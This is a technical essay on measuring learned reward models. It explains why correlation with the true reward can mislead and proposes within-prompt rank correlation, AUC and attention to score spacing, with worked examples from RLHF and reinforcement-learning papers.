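# Why correlation with the true reward is a poor measure of a learned reward model, and what to measure instead

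## What a reward model is used for and how it is judged

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number to an AI system's output. People often check it by measuring the correlation between its scores and the true reward, which it should reproduce. This check can mislead badly, because a reward model that correlates at 0.9 with the true reward can pick the worst of the candidate answers while another that correlates at only 0.2 picks the best.

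Both can happen because correlation measures how closely the scores track the true reward across a whole sample, whereas picking an answer depends only on which score is highest. How much this matters depends on how the scores are used.

### Reward, return and regret

Reward models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function puts a number on each step the system takes. In the notation that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) use in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and landing in state $s'$. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the system's behaviour written as probabilities: how likely it is to take each action in each state. The return of one run (a "trajectory", $\tau$) adds up the rewards along the way,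 with a discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 1 that shrinks the later ones:

$$g(\tau;R) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Training searches for a policy with a high expected return $G_R(\pi)$, the average over the runs that the policy produces.

A language model answering a prompt fits the same scheme, though a little awkwardly. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Liu defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far and the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The reward often comes only when the answer is complete. In that case, it is simpler to treat the whole answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as one action with one reward, $r(x,y)$.

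Regret is the price of having trained on the wrong reward. Write $R$ for the true reward and $\hat R$ for the learned one, and let $\pi_R$ and $\pi_{\hat R}$ be the policies that training on each of them produces. Then

$$\text{regret} = G_R(\pi_R) - G_R(\pi_{\hat R})$$

Both terms in the regret are measured in true reward. The learned reward affects regret only through the policy it led to, so a regret of zero means that the learned reward did no harm in that environment, even if its values look odd.

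### Learning a reward from comparisons

For most real tasks, nobody can write down the reward function, but people can tell which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those preferences for training. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a language model that can follow questions, then collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. They now combine this with imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

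The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives the chance that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices, which Lambert shows is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big)$.

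The preference probability depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to both scores leaves it unchanged. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives a short proof that such shifts leave every preference probability unchanged. Two reward models can therefore give the same probabilities for every comparison in the training data and still rank answers to different prompts differently.

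The sizes of the gaps between scores are only slightly better determined. In principle, they can be estimated from how often judges disagree, since a 73% majority corresponds to a gap of 1. But a single label records only which option the judge preferred. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100, and that the model can learn the difference only if it happens to be trained on pairs that link the two through rewards in between. Noise-free labels carry even less information about the size of a gap. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, always marked the better answer as preferred. This left the scores miscalibrated, so they later rescaled them against softer labels. They also shifted each reward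 model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

Some annotators grade how much better one answer is than another, but Lambert reports that the most common practice is to discard the grade and keep only which answer was preferred. Meta's Llama 2 team included the size of the preference in the loss as a margin. The Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements.

Some reward models learn without comparisons. An outcome reward model learns from answers individually labeled right or wrong and estimates the probability that an answer is correct. A process reward model does something similar for each step of a chain of reasoning. In principle, scores from both kinds of model have a zero point and a unit that Bradley-Terry scores lack.

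### Selecting, training and reading the number

The least demanding use of a reward model is selection. In best-of-n, a system draws $n$ answers to a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the language model unchanged. According to Lambert, "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. In best-of-n, errors in the scores are harmless as long as the best answer still scores highest. The reward model can score good answers too close together, score bad ones too far apart or put the answers below the best one in the wrong order.

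Training a policy requires more of a reward model, because the gaps between rewards now determine how strongly each update changes the policy. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can affect learning. Ibarz and colleagues found their algorithm so sensitive to scale that they renormalised the scores to a standard deviation of 0.05 every 100,000 steps. Liu also warns that "rewards are optimized, not just predicted". As training moves the policy towards high-scoring outputs, it drifts to outputs on which the reward model may be least reliable. A test on outputs from earlier in training can miss this problem entirely.

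Sometimes people use the absolute value of a score. A safety gate blocks any answer that scores below a threshold, and a router sends a prompt to a stronger model when the cheap model's answer scores low. A raw Bradley-Terry score is unsuitable for these uses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, so routing and gating need a further calibration step that converts scores into probabilities.

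Selecting answers for training can involve comparing scores across prompts without this being obvious. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each, from which a developer wants five answers to train on. The best answers to each prompt score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest scores overall instead selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 1 to every score on the fifth prompt would leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. The per-prompt selection would also stay the same, but the overall selection would become all four answers to the fifth prompt plus one other. Ranking answers across prompts therefore relies on per-prompt constants that training doesn't determine.

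### Four measures on four answers

Suppose a system has given four answers to one prompt, and the true reward of each is known.

| Answer | True reward | Score | Rank by true reward | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The reward model has B and C the wrong way round and everything else in order.

Pearson correlation tells how nearly the points lie on a straight line, from -1 to 1. With $r_i$ for the true rewards, $s_i$ for the scores and bars for their means,

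$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

The true rewards differ from their mean by 4, 2, 0 and -6, and the scores differ from theirs by 1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and -1.5. The products of the paired deviations sum to 14. The squared deviations sum to 56 for the true rewards and 5 for the scores, so the correlation is $14/\sqrt{56 \times 5}$, or about 0.84.

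Spearman correlation is the same calculation on the ranks. Only two ranks differ, by one place each, and the result is 0.80.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Four answers make six pairs, the model gets five right, and the accuracy is 0.83. (Kendall's rank correlation subtracts the share of wrong pairs from the share of right ones, which gives 0.67.) In the definition that *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) uses, with $r^*$ for the true reward,

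$$\text{acc}(x) = P_{(y,y')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

Accuracy on these pairs is now the main measure of reward models for language models. It can change a good deal with $\mathcal D$, the distribution that supplies the pairs, and this dependence is easy to overlook.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, requires each answer to be labelled good or bad. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. If A and B are good and C and D are bad, there are four good-bad pairs. The model gets one of them wrong by scoring C above B, so its AUC is 0.75. Pearson correlation also works with such labels, coded as 1 and 0. *ARCHER* (2026), a paper on reasoning in small language models, reports both measures for the same rewards against the correctness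 of the final answer.

Raising the score of A from 3 to 30 doesn't change the order, the Spearman correlation, the pairwise accuracy or the AUC, but the Pearson correlation drops from 0.84 to 0.65.

*CogEvol* (2026) compared an automatic reward with people's ratings, from 0 to 5, of 128 computer-generated teaching pages. When the reward changed from quality judges alone to another configuration, Spearman correlation rose from 0.741 to 0.749 while Pearson correlation fell from 0.715 to 0.675. These changes are small for 128 pages and may be due to chance, but choosing by Spearman would lead to a different configuration than choosing by Pearson.

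Best-of-four on the scores in the table correctly selects A. All four measures penalize the reward model for a mistake that doesn't affect this choice. If the system had drawn only B and C, the same mistake would have reduced the true reward by 2 units.

### Where a true reward is available

All of these measures require a true reward for comparison, which Gleave and colleagues concede is rarely available outside benchmarks. Researchers obtain one in a few ways.

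Simulated tasks come with a reward function. The experimenter hides it from the learner, uses it to generate an artificial teacher's answers to comparisons, and uses it again for evaluation. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with several teachers, each of whom weighs a task's hidden objectives differently. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which studies robot rewards from camera images, also takes its true rewards from the simulator. Its model was not trained to predict exact values, so the paper tests whether the model orders pairs correctly instead of comparing the values directly. The model ordered over 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7.

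The weakness of simulation is that the programmed reward may not be what a person wants. When Ibarz and colleagues used the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, their human annotator penalised deaths, which the game score does not. A reward model that had perfectly learned what the annotator wanted would still have looked faulty when compared with the score.

For language models, a large reward model can take the place of human judges. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters as their "gold" standard, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They could then compute the "true" reward of any answer at a tiny fraction of the cost of human labels. But the gold model only approximates human judgements, so a reward model that agrees with it may still disagree with people.

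Tests with checkable answers don't need a stand-in for the true reward. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* draws on five existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following. It has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, 81,760 in all, and each answer is labeled correct or incorrect. These labels are about as reliable as a true reward gets for language models, but they are coarse, because two correct answers count as equal even if one is barely readable.

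### How the scatter plot became customary

The practice of comparing learned reward with true reward developed in simulated tasks, where both are available. Ibarz and colleagues trained reward models for nine Atari games on comparisons of clips less than two seconds long. To see how well the models had learned, they plotted true reward against learned reward, summed over stretches of 25 and of 1,000 steps. They treated a straight line as perfect alignment, because all the points fall on one when the two rewards are equal up to scale and a constant. The plots were useful for the racing game Enduro, where the training loss looked terrible. It was more than four times its theoretical minimum because the reward model could not distinguish clips that differed by a point or so. Yet the model's predictions correlated highly with the game score, and the agent played well.

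A year later, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) drew the same kind of plot for whole runs in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They had learned rewards from ranked demonstrations of poor play and wanted to know whether those rewards remained accurate on play much better than any demonstration. They linked strong correlation to success: in five of eight Atari games, the predicted returns followed the true ones closely, and in all five the trained policy clearly beat the demonstrator. Q\*bert was an exception. The learned reward extrapolated poorly, but the policy scored about 32,000 points, against 800 for the best demonstration, after finding a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board.

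Gleave and colleagues then summarized such plots with a number, the Pearson correlation between episode returns, as a baseline to compare with their proposed distance between rewards. Researchers still report correlations, and not only as a baseline. For example, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) reports correlations between learned and true reward functions in six simulated locomotion tasks, and plots how they change as the feedback gets noisier.

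## How a reward model can classify well and correlate weakly with the true reward

A reward model can put every pair of answers to a prompt in the right order and still correlate at only 0.3 with the true reward. The scores may be spaced differently from the true rewards, good answers may be rare in the test set, or the scores may include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Switching to Spearman correlation fixes the uneven spacing but not the other two problems.

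### Stretched scores

Suppose a system draws $n$ answers with true rewards $0, 1, 2, \ldots, n-1$, and the reward model gives the answer with true reward $k$ a score of $b^k$, for some $b > 1$. Better answers always score higher, so pairwise accuracy is 1 and best-of-n always picks the best answer.

Pearson correlation falls anyway as $b$ grows. For ten answers it is 0.80 at $b=2$, where the scores run from 1 to 512, and 0.57 at $b=10$, where they run from 1 to a billion. With scores that spread out, nine of the ten are small next to the tenth. For very large $b$ the scores amount to a marker that equals 1 for the best answer and 0 for all the others. The marker's covariance with the true reward is $(n-1)/2n$, its variance is $(n-1)/n^2$, and the variance of the true rewards is $(n^2-1)/12$, so

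$$\rho \;\to\; \frac{(n-1)/2n}{\sqrt{\dfrac{n-1}{n^2}\cdot\dfrac{n^2-1}{12}}} = \sqrt{\frac{3}{n+1}}$$

The limit is 0.52 for ten answers, 0.30 for 32 and 0.05 for a thousand.

When the true rewards are evenly spaced, no set of scores that ranks the answers correctly can have a correlation below this limit. Any increasing set of scores is a sum of steps, each of which adds a fixed amount to the score of every answer above a certain rank. A sum of steps can't correlate less with the true rewards than its least correlated step, and the lowest correlation comes from a step that separates only the best answer, or only the worst, from the rest. So if the correlation for ten answers with evenly spaced true rewards is below 0.52, the reward model must have put at least one pair in the wrong order.

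Unevenly spaced rewards have no such floor. The lecture slides *Copulas II* (2022) use a standard example from finance: draw $Z$ from a normal distribution and compare $e^Z$ with $e^{\sigma Z}$. Both quantities rise with $Z$, so they always agree on the order. Their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{e^{\sigma}-1}{\sqrt{(e-1)(e^{\sigma^2}-1)}}$$

which is 0.67 at $\sigma=2$, 0.16 at $\sigma=3$ and 0.01 at $\sigma=4$. (A sample of ordinary size would usually give a higher figure, because it would miss the rare enormous values that dominate the formula.)

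A choice of units can be enough to stretch the rewards. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, write the Bradley-Terry model in two equivalent ways. One gives each answer a score $r$. The other gives it a strength $u=e^r$, and the chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is $u_a/(u_a+u_b)$. Both make the same predictions, but they can correlate differently with the true rewards. If those are the whole numbers from 0 to 9 and the model has learned them perfectly, the correlation is 1 for $r$ and 0.72 for $u$.

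Training can also stretch the scores. With noise-free labels, widening the gap between the scores of two correctly ordered answers always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. The size of the gaps then depends on when training stops and on whatever else limits them, and neither has much to do with the true reward.

### Few good answers

Many tests label answers only as right or wrong, which we can code as 1 and 0. Let $p$ be the share of right answers. Suppose the reward model's scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are $d$ apart.

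The score of a random good answer minus that of a random bad one has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The formula doesn't contain $p$.

The correlation does depend on $p$. The covariance of scores and labels is $d\,p(1-p)$ and the variance of the labels is $p(1-p)$. The variance of the scores is $1+d^2p(1-p)$, of which the 1 comes from the spread within each group and the rest from the distance between the groups. Hence

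$$\rho = \frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1+d^2p(1-p)}}$$

The Spearman correlation follows in the same way from the ranks, with tied labels sharing their average rank. It works out at $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}\,(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$. For a reward model with $d=2$:

| Share of good answers | AUC | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
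| 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Spearman correlation doesn't solve this problem, and it is slightly worse than Pearson when good answers are rare. Even a perfect reward model, with an AUC of 1, has a Spearman correlation of only 0.17 when 1% of the answers are good. The labels give 99% of the answers the same rank while the scores spread them out, and all of that spread counts as disagreement.

Psychologists have long known that a correlation shrinks when one group is much rarer than the other, because they often relate a test score to something rare, such as a diagnosis. *When Effect Sizes Disagree* (McGrath and Meyer, 2006) showed that the choice between the correlation and the standardised difference $d$ can change a study's conclusion. Based on that work, Cambridge's CBU statistics Wiki lists how large $d$ must be to give the same correlation as the groups become less equal. A difference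 that counts as large at $d=0.80$ with equal groups has to reach 4.02 when one group makes up 99% of the sample. Babchishin and Helmus (2015) examined 109 real correlations from 60,415 participants and found that both Pearson's and Kendall's correlations shrank as the split moved away from 50%.

The same arithmetic applies to reward models. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained language models to avoid toxic text, then tried to recover the reward from the models' behaviour. They tested the recovered rewards on 500 sentences, half of them toxic. Their larger model's scores averaged 7.10 for non-toxic sentences and -18.63 for toxic ones, with a standard deviation of about 9.6 in each group, so $d$ is about 2.7. If the scores are roughly normal, the AUC is 0.97 and the correlation with the labels is 0.80. If only one sentence in a hundred were toxic,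 the same reward model would have the same AUC, but its correlation with the labels would be 0.26.

The low correlation reflects a real difficulty in finding rare good answers. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the model with $d=2$ passes 84% of the good answers and 16% of the bad ones. If only 1% of answers are good, about 5% of those that pass are good, so the model would be useless as a safety gate. In best-of-100 with exactly one good answer, the model ranks that answer first about one time in three, which is far better than chance but well short of what an AUC of 0.92 might suggest. However, the correlation depends on the test set as much as on the reward model, so correlations from test sets with different shares of good answers aren't comparable. This is a reason to report AUC as well, as *ARCHER* does.

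### A separate constant for each prompt

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, give the usual reason for choosing Pearson correlation, which is that adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number changes neither the preferences it represents nor the correlation. That is true, but the correlation is unaffected only when the same constant is added across the whole data set, whereas Bradley-Terry training on answers to the same prompt leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

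Three prompts with three answers each are enough to show the damage:

| Prompt | True rewards | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 6, 7, 8 |

The reward model orders all nine within-prompt pairs correctly and gets the reward gap in each pair exactly right. Across all nine answers, though, its Pearson correlation with the true reward is 0.32.

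In general, let the constants have $s$ times the standard deviation that the true reward has within a prompt, and suppose that all prompts have the same average true reward. The constants add nothing to the covariance with the true reward, but they multiply the variance of the scores by $1+s^2$. The pooled correlation is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

or 0.71 at $s=1$, 0.32 at $s=3$ (the case in the table) and 0.10 at $s=10$. If the prompts also differ in their average true reward, with a spread of $m$ times the spread within a prompt, and the constants are unrelated to those differences, the correlation drops by a further factor of $\sqrt{1+m^2}$. With $m=1$ and $s=3$ it is 0.22.

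Spearman correlation is also 0.32 for the nine answers, because ranking them all together does not remove the constants. Subtracting each prompt's average score from its scores, and its average true reward from its true rewards, does remove them. For the table, the correlation between these centred values is exactly 1.

A real reward model is one network that scores every prompt, so its constants won't be random. They may follow the topic or length of the prompt, and they may partly track how good the answers to that prompt really are. (In tasks with many steps, potential shaping can depress the correlation in a similar way, by adding terms that leave the best policy unchanged.)

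### What ranking and centring repair

| Cause | Pearson | Spearman | Pearson after centring within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched scores ($n=10$, $b=10$) | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Few good answers ($d=2$, $p=0.01$) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Constants per prompt ($s=3$) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

Centring doesn't improve the correlation for the stretched scores, because all ten answers belong to one prompt and subtracting the same constant from every score leaves a correlation unchanged. It doesn't help when good answers are rare either, provided they are about equally rare on every prompt.

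Real scores can easily be both stretched and shifted, in which case neither remedy is enough alone. A sensible measure is then the Spearman correlation computed separately for each prompt and averaged across prompts. For right-or-wrong labels, the equivalent is an AUC that compares good and bad answers only within the same prompt.

### Whether order is all a reward model has to learn

If stretching the scores never changes which answer wins, perhaps the spacing doesn't matter and nobody should try to measure it. Sun and colleagues make this argument. The purpose of a reward model, as they see it, is to find good outputs, so it is enough to learn the true reward up to a monotonic transformation. For any two distinct prompt-answer pairs they require only that

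$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

which means that the learned and true rewards always agree on which is better. They call this order consistency, and they note that it suffices for selecting among sampled outputs and for contextual bandits (problems in which the system sees a situation, acts once and gets a reward). A language model that writes one whole answer to a prompt roughly fits that description.

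One consequence is that the Bradley-Terry model becomes optional. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict separately for each answer whether it won or lost its comparison, then using the classifier's raw output as the score. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two data sets, and judged the reward models by best-of-n. Best-of-n was a practical choice because it takes little compute and needs no tuning. But it depends only on the order of the scores, so the runs can't show whether getting the order right is enough for training.

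Human labels are noisy, but Sun and colleagues also prove that agreeing with them is nearly as good as agreeing with the true reward, under very demanding conditions. With both of the theorem's error parameters at 0.05, the reward model must agree with 99.75% of the labels, and the annotators must be right at least 97% of the time on almost all pairs. The theorem then guarantees the correct order on a little under 75% of pairs. Real models may do much better than this worst case, but real annotators are probably less accurate than the theorem requires. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), a longer version of the paper, works through an example with normally distributed rewards in which annotators label between 67% and 84% of pairs correctly, depending on their skill and on how varied the answers are. Even a reward model that ordered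 every pair correctly would disagree with at least 16% of those labels.

Order consistency is also stricter than it looks, because it covers answers to different prompts. The reward model with the three shifted prompts fails it because it scores the worst answer to prompt 2 higher (3) than the best answer to prompt 1 (2). Yet best-of-n with that model always picks the best answer in the sample. To get the order right across prompts, developers would need comparisons across prompts. The longer version recommends collecting them, on the grounds that answers to different prompts tend to differ more in reward and are therefore easier to tell apart. This assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the size of the gap, but people may not compare a poem with tax advice as reliably as they compare two poems.

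The more serious objection is that a reward model can rank every outcome correctly and still favour the wrong action when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one action earns a true reward of 5 for certain and another earns 0 or 9 on the toss of a coin. The safe action is better, because the gamble averages 4.5. A reward model that scores the three outcomes 0, 5 and 20 ranks them correctly, but the gamble's average score is now 10 against 5 for the safe action, so a policy trained on it will take the gamble. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) concludes more generally that order alone isn't enough to find the best policy in environments with randomness.

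### What comparisons reveal about the gaps

If spacing can matter, the next thing to ask is how much comparison data reveal about it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a gap shows in how often annotators disagree, and Skalse and colleagues work out what can be recovered from this. Write $P$ for the chance of preferring behaviour $\zeta_2$ to behaviour $\zeta_1$, $G$ for the return and $\beta$ for the annotator's reliability. Then

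$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta\,\big(G(\zeta_2)-G(\zeta_1)\big)$$

Anyone who knows $P$ and $\beta$ can calculate the gap. The table shows what unlimited data of each kind would determine. The row on prompts follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the other rows are results from Skalse and colleagues.

| Data | What they determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy (Bradley-Terry) choices between any two stretches of behaviour | The reward of every possible step | Only steps that can't happen |
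| Noisy choices between answers to the same prompt | The gaps within each prompt | One constant per prompt |
| Error-free choices between any two stretches of behaviour | Their order | The scale, and in some environments much of the spacing |
| Choices between gambles over complete runs | The relative size of the gaps between runs | The scale and a constant |

The top row is so strong because it allows comparisons with an empty stretch of behaviour, whose return of zero fixes the zero point. Nobody collects such comparisons for language models.

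Skalse and colleagues stress that these results depend on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise, and both conditions matter a lot in practice. If 100 annotators label the same pair and 73 prefer one answer, the estimated gap is 1 with a standard error of about 0.2. If 99 prefer it, the estimated gap is 4.6 with a standard error of about 1. Large gaps are hard to measure because they all produce nearly unanimous votes, so Sun and colleagues advise comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. Real data sets also have far fewer than 100 labels per pair. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical one compares each answer once, which makes $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ answers, whereas the public arena that ranks chatbots had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. With only one comparison per answer, a reward model can only estimate gaps by generalising from similar answers.

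The spacing of the learned rewards depends on the assumed form of the noise. The main alternative to Bradley-Terry, Thurstone's model from 1927, assumes normally distributed noise. The reward gap behind a 99% majority is 4.6 times the gap behind a 73% majority under Bradley-Terry, but 3.8 times under Thurstone. An evaluator would find very little in an ordinary data set to show which spacing is right.

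The percentage of votes an answer wins may also be a poor measure of how much better it is. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each annotator is perfectly consistent but has personal biases, so votes split because annotators differ. Under that assumption, a 99% majority means that hardly anyone's bias outweighs the difference in quality between the two answers. Fixing a typo might win 99% of votes while improving the answer only slightly, and the model would learn a large gap between the two versions. This would also stretch the scores, and collecting more votes wouldn't correct it.

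Sun and colleagues are right that selection needs only order. The data also contain information beyond the order, as Skalse and colleagues say, and training can need it, but it is much less reliable than the order. If a reward model has a within-prompt Spearman correlation near 1 and a much lower Pearson correlation on finely graded true rewards, best-of-n will work well with it, but someone who plans to train a policy on its scores has a reason to check their spacing first.

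### Published cases

The three mechanisms follow from arithmetic, so we know they are possible without having observed them. There is little published evidence on how often they occur in real reward models. Most of the relevant papers report a weak correlation alongside a policy that trained well, rather than a high AUC or pairwise accuracy.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* is the clearest case. The researchers simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of typical situations, and preferences between such descriptions. For each kind, they trained reward models on 10,000 pieces of feedback, repeated this with five data sets, and then trained agents on the learned rewards alone. In the Humanoid task, where a simulated figure learns to walk, agents came close to expert performance even though the learned rewards correlated less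 with the true reward than in the other locomotion tasks. This was clearest for rewards learned from demonstrations. In the Ant task, the correlation was high but the agent was mediocre. The paper presents the correlations as plots and heat maps, so it is hard to say exactly how low they were in the Humanoid task.

A possible explanation is that the researchers used demonstrations to train the reward model to prefer segments of expert behaviour to segments of random behaviour. A model can do that perfectly however unevenly it spaces the rewards for behaviour in between. Uneven spacing would weaken the correlation with the true reward but still steer the agent toward expert behaviour. This is a guess, but it fits the finding that corrections, which also come from the expert's behaviour and not from reward values, produced the other low correlations. The researchers also found that moderate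 noise in the feedback sometimes improved the trained agent while making the learned reward less accurate.

*Eureka* (2023) has the most striking numbers, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. It used GPT-4 to write reward functions as code for simulated robots, trained policies on them, and had GPT-4 revise the code based on the results. The final rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 in another. On the nine tasks, most of the correlations between GPT-4's rewards and the human ones were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though the policies trained on GPT-4's rewards did much better than those trained on the human ones.

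However, the human rewards in that comparison were hand-made aids to learning, not the true reward, and success was measured by a separate task score. Because these aids were imperfect, it isn't surprising that GPT-4's rewards had a low correlation with them. GPT-4's rewards were also written rather than learned, and the procedure kept the ones whose policies scored best, so this selection partly explains the good training results. *Eureka* still shows that an evaluator should be careful about which reward to treat as the true one.

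Two further papers report related results, but neither shows a reward model that classifies well and correlates weakly with the true reward. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) found that a higher Kendall's correlation between learned and true returns didn't necessarily mean a better policy, but the method with the highest correlation also had the highest accuracy on the validation set. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), reward models that were poor at telling successful moments from failed ones sometimes still trained a useful policy on a robot insertion task. Very high classification scores reliably went with good policies.

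Joselowitz and colleagues also report a classification result and a rank correlation for one learned reward, in a small demonstration. They built 500 sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}", half of them with a toxic adjective, and recovered a reward from a model trained to avoid the toxic ones. The recovered reward had a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.75, which works out to 398 of 500 sentences classified correctly, but its Kendall's correlation was only 0.40. Most of the contrast between the fair classification and the weak correlation comes from ties. When the true reward takes just two values in equal numbers, the usual tie-corrected Kendall's correlation can't exceed 0.71, however good the reward model is. Given that ceiling, 0.40 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.78, which is in line with the 80% accuracy.

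## What a correlation predicts about training, and where the prediction fails

The best argument for correlation is that when training changes a policy only slightly, the gain in true reward is proportional to the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the policy's own outputs. A reward model with a correlation of 0.6 gives 60% of the improvement that the true reward would give for the same amount of change. But training usually changes the policy more than slightly, and people rarely report the correlation on the policy's own outputs.

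### The first step of training

In RLHF, developers usually maximise the learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, $\pi_0$. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is zero when the two are the same, and it grows as the new policy favours outputs that the old one rarely produced. If the new policy drops half of the old one's outputs and doubles the probability of the other half, the divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69.

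Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the policy that maximises this penalised reward exactly. It multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta\hat r(x,y)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the scores tilt the policy. Real training algorithms only approximate this.

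As $\beta$ increases, the probability of an output grows in proportion to how far its score lies above the policy's average score. Differentiating the average true reward therefore gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[r] = \mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}\big[r\,(\hat r-\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[\hat r])\big] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(r,\hat r)$$

At the start of training, the covariance between the true and learned rewards is $\rho\,\sigma\,\hat\sigma$, where $\rho$ is their correlation and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ are their respective standard deviations under $\pi_0$. A small tilt $\beta$ therefore raises the expected true reward by about $\beta\rho\sigma\hat\sigma$.

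The KL divergence grows at the rate $\beta\,\text{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(\hat r)$, so for a small tilt it is about $\beta^2\hat\sigma^2/2$. Solving for $\beta$ and substituting gives

$$\text{gain} \approx \rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, a true reward that varies by 2 points and a KL of 0.02, the policy gains about 0.2 points. The spread of the learned reward has cancelled out, so it doesn't affect how much the policy gains for a given distance. (It does affect how quickly training covers that distance, which is where reward variance comes in.)

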